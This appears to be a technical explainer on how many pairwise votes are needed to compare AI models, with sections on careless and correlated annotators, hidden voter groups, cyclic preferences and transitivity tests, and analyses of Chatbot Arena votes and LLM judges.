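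The other common alternative is the Copeland winner, the item with the highest Copeland score. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) defines this score as the number of other items an item beats more often than not. There is always at least one Copeland winner, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) extends the definition to voters who may say "no preference". An item gets half a point for each opponent against which "no preference" is the most likely answer.

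A Copeland winner can take many more comparisons to find than a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner has no losses, so the learner can rule out each rival by finding a single loss. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) explains that to identify a Copeland winner, the learner has to show that the chosen item has few losses and that every other item has at least as many. If the Copeland winner has eight losses, the learner may have to find eight losses for each of the other items.

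Bengs and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of (n²/m²) × ln(1/f) comparisons in the worst case, about as many as settling every pair separately. For 20 items with margins of 0.1, settling all 190 pairs takes about 57,000 comparisons, ten times the Condorcet budget. If the preferences are transitive, an algorithm can infer the results of many pairs without testing them, so the number of comparisons grows with n log n instead of n².

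### Choosing a language model when comparisons have different prices

Gharat and colleagues apply these ideas to language models that differ in price per answer, aiming to find the Condorcet winner at the lowest total cost. Each comparison costs the sum of the two models' prices. All seven preference datasets they checked had a Condorcet winner, even though several contained cycles.

The cheapest way to rule out a model is to compare it with the opponent that gives the most evidence per dollar. In the paper's three-model example, model 1 beats model 2 63% of the time and model 3 65% of the time, and model 2 beats model 3 60% of the time. If all three models cost the same, the best way to rule out model 3 is to compare it with model 1. If model 1 costs four times as much as each of the others, comparing models 2 and 3 is better value, even though each vote gives less than half as much information.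 As f approaches zero, the paper's formula implies that this saves 4%, rising to 33% if model 1 costs 19 times as much as each of the others.

Their algorithm, DCTAS, estimates the win probabilities as votes arrive and spends more on the best-value pairs. As f approaches zero, its total cost approaches the theoretical minimum. Gharat and colleagues tested it on simulated votes, using win rates from Arena votes on four kinds of task as the true probabilities. They required a failure probability of one in ten billion and ran each method 100 times. The table shows average costs, in units that aren't comparable between rows.

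| Task | DCTAS | Same method, ignoring prices | Saving | DCTAS with a simpler stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 2,823 | 2,931 | 4% | 1,461 |
| Text to text | 21.5 | 22.8 | 6% | 12.8 |
| Vision | 77.0 | 78.9 | 2% | 42.6 |
| Search | 1,015 | 1,079 | 6% | 973 |

The savings from using prices are small, and the savings for images and vision could be due to chance. The stopping rule matters more. The simpler rule ends the comparisons once one model's win rate against every other model is above one half with high confidence, and it cuts the cost by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks. DCTAS's own rule has the better theoretical guarantee, but only in the limit as f goes to zero.

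Gharat and colleagues count only the price of the models' answers. If paying an annotator to judge two answers costs much more than the answers themselves, every comparison costs about the same, and the cheapest plan is close to the one with the fewest votes.

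## How do careless, repeated and disagreeing voters change the number?

The budgets so far apply when every vote is an attentive judgement by a different person. In practice, some people click without reading, some annotators cast hundreds of votes each, and attentive people disagree. Careless and repeated votes raise the number of comparisons needed. Disagreement is already part of the win probability, so it needs no correction, but it changes what a result means.

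### Careless votes

Let e be the error rate, the chance that a recorded vote is the opposite of what the voter prefers. B gets a vote either from someone who prefers B and records it correctly or from someone who prefers C and records it wrongly. If B's true win probability is ½ + m, its recorded one is

(1 − e)(½ + m) + e(½ − m) = ½ + (1 − 2e)m.

Errors therefore shrink the margin from m to (1 − 2e)m. The number of votes needed grows as one over the margin squared, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The table shows the effect on a true 60% win rate, at 5% significance and 90% power.

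| Error rate e | Recorded win rate | Budget multiplied by | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 | 263 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 | 411 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.8 | 731 |
| 30% | 54% | 6.3 | 1,640 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 | 6,600 |

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as someone who judges some pairs properly and chooses at random on the rest. Half of the random choices will be right, so if an annotator chooses at random on 20% of pairs, e is 10%.

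Carelessness may do less damage to easy comparisons than a coin-flip model predicts. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also consider annotators whose Bradley-Terry curve is too flat, as if every score gap were smaller. Halving the gaps lowers a 95% win rate to 81%, whereas flipping a coin on half the pairs lowers it to 72.5%. For close pairs, the two models give practically the same result.

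Removing careless voters eliminates only part of the extra voting they make necessary. If 30% of voters click at random and the others are careful, keeping everyone about doubles the number of votes needed (1/0.7² is 2.04). A perfect filter would discard 30% of the votes, so the number to collect would still be 1.43 times what it would be if every voter were careful. Compared with keeping everyone, the filter saves 30% of the votes, minus any used to find the careless voters.

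You can't tell from the votes on a single comparison who is careless. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a 60% preference among fully attentive users produces the same votes as a unanimous preference among users who pay attention a fifth of the time. They propose showing users answers from two models of unequal strength and checking who favors the stronger one. This requires knowing how often attentive people favor it, which they suggest estimating from a few tens of careful votes. A sample that small would give only a rough margin, and the estimates of attention would be off in proportion.

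Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three preference datasets, telling whether one annotator is fully attentive takes roughly 100 to 500 votes checked against an expert's, even with an ideal test that uses the true win probability of every pair. A manager who only counts how often the annotator and the expert agree may need many more. For example, if every pair splits 70–30 and the expert votes like anyone else, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who clicks at random on a fifth of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 8,000 checks.

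Asking an annotator some questions twice can take far fewer comparisons than checking their answers against an expert's, because it doesn't matter whether the expert shares their taste. If attentive people repeat their answer 95% of the time, about 90 repeated pairs are enough to tell the same two annotators apart. Golden questions, which are test items with known answers, work about as well. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend choosing ones that look like ordinary items and whose answers are almost certain. If 98% of attentive people give the known answer, about 55 questions are enough.

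Real people may be less consistent than that. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a fixed preference and made independent errors, 68% would mean an error rate of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With only 75 comparisons, the error rate could be from about 12% to 31%. Some of the reversals may also be changes of mind about answers of nearly equal quality.

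The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 10% of votes go to C whatever the voters prefer, perhaps because C is longer. B's true share of 55% then falls to 49.5% of the recorded votes, and collecting more votes makes the wrong conclusion, that voters prefer C, look more certain.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find signs of such a bias in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their inconsistency therefore can't be treated as noise that averages out, though the new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because inconsistent annotators might also hold more permissive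 views. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Two attentive people often disagree. If a pair has margin m, two random voters who make no mistakes agree with probability ½ + 2m². This is 52% when voters split 60–40 and 68% when they split 80–20.

If two annotators agree on 68% of pairs, they could have identical preferences but each err on 20% of pairs, or make no errors on pairs where people's preferences truly split 80–20. In both cases, the recorded margin is 0.3 and a test needs about 29 votes. Better instructions or more careful annotators would reduce that number only in the first case.

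This makes published estimates of noise hard to use. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab on five common preference datasets. Cleanlab is a program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
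| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

If these were error rates, they would multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 21 for HH-RLHF and by 500 for SHP. But Cleanlab can't distinguish a mistake from an honest minority vote. On a pair that splits 60–40, four in ten votes go against the majority even if nobody makes a mistake. Pan and colleagues also have the model score each answer on its own. An answer that lost to an excellent alternative can look good alone, which may explain part of the high figures for datasets that record only which of two answers won. A low figure doesn't prove that people voted carefully, since a model can easily predict votes that share a bias.

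### Many votes from few people

People have lasting tastes, so two votes by the same person tend to be more alike than votes by two strangers. Let r be the correlation between two votes by one person on the same comparison, for example between two chatbots across many prompts. If each person casts c votes, the variance of the overall win rate is larger than for independent votes by a factor called the design effect:

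design effect = 1 + (c − 1)r.

The "1" is the variance of a single vote, and each of the person's other c − 1 votes adds a fraction r of that variance. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent votes.

Suppose 20 annotators cast 500 votes each and r is 0.02, a mild correlation. Each annotator's win rate for B then typically differs from the overall rate by about seven percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, so the 10,000 votes carry about as much information as 900 independent ones. The next table shows what happens when the same 10,000 votes are spread over more people.

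| People | Votes each | Worth in independent votes | Win rate detectable with 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 911 | 55.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 3,360 | 52.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8,470 | 51.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 51.6% |

One person's votes are never worth more than 1/r independent votes, however many they cast. With r = 0.02 the limit is 50 per person, so the 20 annotators together can never provide more evidence about what people in general prefer than 1,000 independent votes would.

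In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people each rated 290 outputs from each of eight AI systems, nearly 7,000 ratings in all. The ordinary analysis found very strong evidence that the systems differed in quality. But the raters favored different systems, and the evidence disappeared (p = 0.76) when the analysis treated them as a sample from a larger population. The ratings therefore measure the preferences of those three people but provide very little evidence about what others would prefer.

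Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect using a set of social media comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation included which raters shared a batch, the smallest number of ratings that could distinguish two models rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. They tested only a few numbers of ratings, and 1,000 was the only one between those two, so the true increase could be anywhere from just over twofold to fivefold or more.

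Repeated AI judgements are even more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when the same model rates the same item ten times, so the ten ratings provide only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using different models helps only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

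Lee found almost no correlation among Arena votes. Allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated left the estimated variance practically unchanged. However, Arena visitors write their own prompts and seldom reuse one, so nearly every group in this test contains a single vote, which has nothing to correlate with. The test also doesn't group votes by voter. The Arena data that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyzes can't be grouped that way because they don't identify voters, though one person may have voted several times.

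The correction is probably small for a public website if most visitors vote only a few times. For example, five votes per person on the same two models, with r = 0.02, give a design effect of 1.08. For a small team of paid annotators, the correction can be the largest factor in the budget.

### What a 60% win rate can mean

If B wins 60% of votes, everyone might lean slightly towards B, or 60% of people might be certain of B and 40% equally certain of C. Or 20% might firmly prefer B while the other 80% have no preference but have to choose. If each person votes once, all three populations produce the same results.

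| Population | Votes for B | Two different people agree | One person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks B 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 60% always pick B, 40% always pick C | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| 20% always pick B, 80% pick at random | 60% | 52% | 60% |

Detecting the preference for B takes 263 votes in each case, and no number of single votes can show which case is true. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves in general that anonymous forced choices determine the overall win rate, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many voters have no preference.

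Asking people the same question twice gives one of the missing numbers, the amount of lasting disagreement between them. Saravanan and colleagues show that this depends on how much more often different people disagree with each other than one person disagrees with themselves. Half of this difference is the variance of people's personal win rates. In the second row of the table, the difference is 48 percentage points and the variance is 0.24, the largest possible with a 60% win rate. In the first row, both are zero. Offering a "no preference" button gives the other missing number, the share of people in the third row who are choosing at random.

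Extreme cases are easy to tell apart. If everyone leans 60–40, five people will all repeat their answers less than 4% of the time. Measuring the self-agreement rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 people voting twice. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee for similar precision requires about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single votes, because it uses much looser inequalities. These figures all assume that the second answer is a fresh judgement. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more certain than they are.

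If everyone leans slightly towards B, a developer who gives everyone B won't disappoint anyone very much, but if 40% of people are certain they prefer C, it would be better to offer both.

### Identifying hidden groups of voters

The same problem arises with more than two options. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is everyone's second choice. In another population, half the people rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair still splits 50–50, but C is everyone's second choice. Single votes on pairs can't distinguish these populations, but asking each person to rank all three answers does so immediately.

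The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a general theorem that pairwise votes can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. This should be read as applying to votes that can't be linked to a person. If one consistent person votes on A–B, B–C and A–C, those votes contain the same information as a ranking. Recording an anonymous ID for each voter is therefore an easy alternative to collecting rankings, as long as people vote more than once.

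Hidden groups can also change which option appears best. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader and summaries of three lengths. The numbers are Bradley-Terry scores.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
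| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average score, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of votes. Each strong preference counts for little more than a mild one, because a vote records only which summary won. It would take about 260,000 votes to establish that medium is ahead, and no number of votes would show that its average score is the lowest.

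Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the average score from anonymous votes. An approximate correction is possible if each vote comes with a second vote by the same user. If every type of user votes on every pair, the researchers can train a language model directly towards the correct answer, but only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. They prove that no training objective of this kind can use the discarded pairs. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type, which requires enough votes from each.

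The average score may not be the right goal. The scores measure how consistently a person chooses one option over another, and someone can consistently choose the longer summary without caring much about it.

It is sometimes impossible to tell from existing data whether hidden groups of voters caused an odd pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes between closely related models don't fit a single score per model. This could be due to differences between voters or to the way one person compares two similar answers, and Arena data isn't enough to tell which.

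### More votes per pair or more pairs?

With a fixed number of votes, an organizer can better estimate how often one model beats another overall by collecting one vote on each of many pairs of answers than by collecting several votes on each of fewer pairs. Votes on the same pair are all affected by the peculiarities of its prompt, so the design effect applies again, with r now the correlation between those votes.

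In the earlier example, B wins 70% of votes on half the prompts and 30% on the other half. The correlation is 0.16, so collecting five votes per pair gives a design effect of 1.64. An organizer would need 64% more votes than with one vote per pair.

This changes if each new pair is expensive, for example because an expert has to write the prompt. The best number of votes per pair is then

√((cost of a new pair / cost of a vote) × (1 − r)/r).

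If a new pair costs as much as four votes and r is 0.16, the best number is between four and five.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports spreading votes out. In its tests on emotion labels, spreading a fixed budget of labels over more items did better than collecting more labels per item at all 15 combinations of dataset and budget. On each of three datasets, a second extra label on the same item improved predictions by less than 40% as much as the first extra label. Emotion labels aren't preferences, but in both cases labels on the same item give overlapping information, which is why spreading them out helps.

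Most evidence for collecting more votes per item comes from studies with a different goal. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests of which of two models better matches human ratings. More ratings per item worked best when the test measured the average distance from the human ratings, while more items worked best when it counted the items on which each model was closer. Pandita and colleagues found that on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the designs that succeeded with the fewest total ratings used 40 to 100 ratings per conversation for several measures. On the toxicity comments, one rating per comment was enough when the measure was accuracy. Finding out how people split on a particular item requires many ratings of that item, however many other items are rated.

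Reliable verdicts on individual pairs also take many votes. If a pair splits 70–30, one vote matches the majority preference 70% of the time, the majority of three votes 78%, and the majority of five 84%. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories. The average of five readers had a reliability of about 0.27, on a scale where 1 means another five readers would reproduce the differences between pairs. Reaching 0.60, the figure for five readers in an earlier study of story quality, would take about 20 readers per pair.

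A reasonable compromise is to collect one vote on most pairs and repeated votes on a few hundred chosen at random. The single votes give the overall win rate, and the repeated ones show how much people disagree with each other and with themselves.

### Reporting a subgroup separately

Detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,051 decisive votes, whether among all voters or within a subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of voters, getting that many votes from it takes about 10,500 votes in all, unless the organizer recruits extra voters from the subgroup.

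Showing that two groups differ takes even more votes, because the difference between two estimates is noisier than either estimate. The number of votes needed in each group is 5.25 divided by the squared difference in win rates, so a difference of five percentage points requires 2,100 votes per group, or 4,200 in total.

Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of false positives. With ten separate tests at the 5% level and no real preferences, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Using a threshold of 0.5% for each test lowers the overall risk to 5% but raises the votes needed per subgroup from 1,051 to about 1,670.

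These numbers all apply only to independent votes. If two of the 20 annotators in the earlier example belong to a subgroup, their 1,000 votes count as about 91 independent votes, which isn't enough to detect even a 64% win rate with 80% power. More votes from the same two people could never raise that total above 100 independent votes, so the only solution is to recruit more people from the subgroup.

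## What if preferences go in circles, or no single score fits them?

Preferences go in circles if A beats B more often than not, B beats C and C beats A. No order of the three options agrees with all these majorities, and collecting more votes doesn't help. But true cycles seem to be rare, and many apparent ones come from too few votes. More often, the options have a clear order but the Bradley-Terry model gets the odds wrong for some pairs.

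### How cycles arise

One person's preferences can form a cycle if different features decide different comparisons. Suppose answer A makes four useful points in 100 words, B makes five in 200 words, and C makes six in 300 words. A reader picks the shorter answer unless the longer one makes at least two more points. This reader prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Tversky (1969) reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that people show consistent and predictable cycles of this kind under certain experimental conditions.

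Another rule that can produce a cycle is to choose whichever lottery is more likely to pay more. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Anyone following this rule would therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

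A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785, although *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections.

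You can sometimes tell from the win rates which kind of cycle it is. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200% if everyone's preferences are consistent. Three win rates of 70% add up to 210%, so at least some of the people must have cyclic preferences themselves. If the total is 200% or less, the cycle could have either cause.

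### How sampling produces false cycles

If three options are equally good and each pair gets an odd number of votes, each option in a pair is equally likely to win the majority. The three pairs have eight equally likely combinations of winners, and two of these are cycles, so the chance of an apparent cycle is 25%.

False cycles also occur when the options differ. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, almost exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts. The table shows how often the majorities form a cycle anyway.

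| Votes on each pair | Chance of a false cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 11 | 20% |
| 51 | 9% |
| 101 | 4% |
| 201 | 0.8% |

More items create more chances for false cycles. If 100 Bradley-Terry items have scores evenly spaced over two units and each pair gets one vote, about one in five of the 161,700 triples will look cyclic.

To confirm a true cycle among three options, an experimenter has to show that all three majorities are real. If each option beats the next 55% of the time, this takes about 970 votes per pair, or 2,900 in all, for 80% power at 5% significance. These numbers apply only if the experimenter chose the three options and the direction of the cycle beforehand. Someone who searches thousands of triples for the most convincing cycle needs a much stricter significance threshold.

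### Wrong odds and wrong winners

One score per item can fail to fit the votes even when the preferences don't form a cycle. The table compares two sets of true win rates with the rates Bradley-Terry would estimate from unlimited votes spread evenly over the three pairs.

| Pair | No cycle: true rate | Bradley-Terry estimate | Cycle: true rate | Bradley-Terry estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 54% | 60% | 52% |
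| B over C | 60% | 54% | 60% | 52% |
| A over C | 52% | 58% | 45% | 53% |

Without the cycle, the model ranks the options correctly but misestimates the odds. Someone using its 54% estimate to plan a test of A against B would plan to collect about 1,640 votes when 263 are enough. With the cycle, the model predicts the wrong winner for A against C, and more votes make that prediction more precise without correcting it.

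Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split the log-odds of each pair into a difference in scores and a cyclic term. If all the cyclic terms are zero, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. A cyclic term reverses the preference that the scores predict only if it has the opposite sign and is larger than the difference in scores. For A and C, the cyclic term is smaller than the score difference in the case without a cycle (0.24 and 0.32) and larger in the case with one (0.34 and 0.14).

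When one score doesn't fit, the ranking can also depend on which pairs get the most votes. In the cyclic case, Bradley-Terry ranks A first if every pair gets the same number of votes, but C first if A–C gets ten times as many as each other pair. This can happen without a cycle if the misfit is large and the votes are uneven enough. If Bradley-Terry fit the preferences, uneven votes would make the scores less precise, but the order would still be correct with enough votes.

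### What it costs to give up the single score

Without any assumption linking the pairs, we have to estimate n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates instead of n − 1 differences in score. For 100 items, that is 4,950 unknowns instead of 99, and the extra 4,851 are the cyclic terms.

Estimating one pair's win rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 385 votes, so estimating the win rates of all 4,950 pairs among 100 items takes about 1.9 million. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and the items are close in quality, about 38,000 votes give the same accuracy for each pair, because votes against other items also help measure the gap between the two items in a pair. For n items, the first total is n/2 times the second. Without a model, it is also impossible to predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared.

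An assumption weaker than Bradley-Terry can remove the need for most of these extra votes. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that under strong stochastic transitivity alone, the number of votes needed to estimate the full table grows at nearly the same rate as under the one-score models. However, the estimator that achieves this rate is hard to compute.

Some goals don't require the full table. An item's win rate against random opponents estimates its Borda score, whether or not there are cycles. Estimating all 100 Borda scores to within five percentage points takes about 385 comparisons per item. Each vote counts for two items, so that is about 19,000 votes in all, or about 1% of what the full table needs. Finding a Condorcet winner also takes fairly few votes when the margins are clear, but finding a Copeland winner can require votes on nearly every pair.

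A Borda ranking depends on which items are in the set, though. In the cyclic example, A has the highest Borda score, but if B is removed, C beats A. An organizer who only needs to choose between A and C should therefore compare them directly.

### How to test for transitivity

The simplest check is to count cycles. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith's formula does this without examining every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, so an item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting the sum of these over all items from the total number of triples gives the number of cycles. Their coefficient of consistency is one minus this number divided by its largest possible value. It is 1 if there are no cycles and close to 0 if there are many items and the votes are random.

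A count alone can't separate false cycles from true ones. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) make a related criticism of *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study by Kalenscher and colleagues. They argue in a commentary that the study's index of intransitivity has no basis in a quantitative model of how people choose, and they reclassified the participants using formal tests.

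Most formal tests assume that weak transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. Small datasets rarely contain enough evidence to reject that assumption, so passing such a test is only weak evidence of transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails somewhere and looks for evidence in the votes that it holds.

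The test measures the evidence that each pair's majority is real as about 4 × (number of votes) × (observed margin)². Suppose A leads B, B leads C and A leads C in the votes. The true preferences could still form a cycle if the A–C majority is wrong, or if the A–B and B–C majorities are both wrong. The test therefore takes the smaller of the evidence for A–C and the combined evidence for A–B and B–C. It repeats this for every triple and accepts weak transitivity, at 5% significance, only if the smallest result exceeds 4.23.

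Suppose the observed shares exactly match the win rates in the earlier example: 55%, 55% and 60%. With 51 votes per pair, the evidence is about 2.0 for A–C and 1.0 for the other two pairs combined. The result is 1.0, far below 4.23. The test needs about 400 votes per pair, by a normal approximation, to have an 80% chance of confirming that preferences among the three options are transitive.

Toyoda proves that the worst-case false-positive rate is the same for any number of items. But more items make it harder to confirm transitivity, because every triple has to pass. If the better item wins 55% of the votes in every pair, confirming transitivity with 80% power takes about 900 votes per pair for three items and 3,600 for 100 items. The total for 100 items is nearly 18 million votes, nine times as many as estimating every win rate to within five points.

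Toyoda simulated votes on 3, 10 and 15 items, with 100 to 900 votes per pair. When the true preferences contained a clear cycle, Toyoda's test never accepted transitivity in 2,000 runs. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues was generally more powerful when every margin was 0.05, but it requires the user to specify a minimum margin in advance. When some pairs were exactly tied, the earlier test's false-positive rate rose well above 5% as votes accumulated.

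Toyoda's test requires the same number of votes on every pair, so it doesn't directly apply to arena data. It also checks only weak transitivity, so preferences can pass the test even when Bradley-Terry gives the wrong odds, as in the example without a cycle.

### What human choices show

Since Tversky's experiments, researchers have disputed whether individuals have truly cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky used specially constructed gambles, and that his conclusion remained controversial because the analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data and other evidence and concluded that unambiguous evidence of individual cycles was lacking.

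Lotteries like the three above provide some of the best evidence for true cycles. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), among others, argue in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* that such cycles exist. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, they attributed the cycles in their experiments to truly intransitive preferences rather than to noise in choices based on a consistent order. But experimenters design these lotteries to produce cycles, so the results don't show how common cycles are among ordinary options.

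*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* reports Rieskamp and colleagues' conclusion that there is little evidence against weak transitivity but plenty against strong transitivity. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* likewise describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. So people's preferences usually have a consistent order, but a single score for each option often doesn't predict how reliably they will choose one option over another.

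Arena votes fit this pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* analyzes 1.8 million votes on 129 language models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. It multiplies the score gap between related models by a number k:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j).

k is 1 for unrelated models. A larger k means that votes between two models are more lopsided than their scores imply. The estimates exclude ties.

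| Relation | k in the 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k in the 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but the two models' results against other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%.

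Thurstone's general law offers one explanation, because it allows the perceived qualities of two items to be correlated. If two versions of a model share many strengths and weaknesses, these cancel out when a voter compares them, so less noise obscures the real difference. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a multiplier of 1.37 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.47.

The effect remained above 1 in checks for prompt type and voting date. For versions of one model, it falls from 1.37 to 1.19 if ties count as half-wins. The 2025 release has only 135,634 votes, which is too few to establish the size of each of its three multipliers, although they jointly differ from 1 (p = 0.004).

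These multipliers change the odds but can't create a cycle, because multiplying a score gap by a positive number never changes which model is favored. They can still violate strong transitivity. Suppose Bradley-Terry gives a new version a 55% chance of beating the old one, and an unrelated model is almost exactly as good as the old version. If the multiplier for the two versions is 1.37, the new version beats the old one 57% of the time but beats the unrelated model only 55% of the time.

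Correcting the odds barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The average model moves by 2.2 Elo points, and none moves by more than 8. The correction matters more to a lab deciding whether a new version beats the old one. Detecting the 57% win rate takes about 560 direct votes, rather than the 1,051 calculated from a 55% estimate. Direct votes also don't depend on the one-score assumption.

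The same paper tests a model that allows cycles and has four parameters per language model. This model and the other flexible ones improved predictions of held-out votes by at most 0.02% and did worse on pairs missing from the training data. Large, widespread cycles among Arena models therefore seem unlikely. Small cycles could still exist, since the pairs in the main analysis average only about 430 decisive votes, less than half the number needed to confirm a cycle of 55% win rates. Cycles on individual prompts could also cancel out when the analysis pools many prompts.

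### Language models as judges

AI developers often use a language model instead of people to compare answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models as judges of answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. The order of the two answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts, so it was often responding to position rather than quality.

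However, when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models. They did find that a single score per model predicted some win rates wrongly. On average, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers and GPT-4o's as equally good, and it preferred GPT-4o's answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Scores that fit those two results would imply that it also preferred its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but the actual rate was 72%.

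Such misfits matter for benchmarks that compare every model with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the baseline, and any two rankings gave the same position to only 61% of models on average. Some of these differences may be noise between closely matched models. When they instead compared every pair and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

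The share of prompts with at least one cycle can make a judge look less consistent than it is. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if each triple independently had a 0.8% chance of being cyclic, about 36% of documents would have a cycle. Cycles were more concentrated for the least consistent judge, Mistral Small 3.1. On its worst document, 30% of triples were cyclic, more than coin flips would produce on average.

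Gupta and Kumar also tried removing the cycles by reversing as few judgements as possible. This moved the ranking closer to the human ranking for one judge, further from it for another, and made no difference for two. Each shift was equivalent to swapping one pair of summarization systems.

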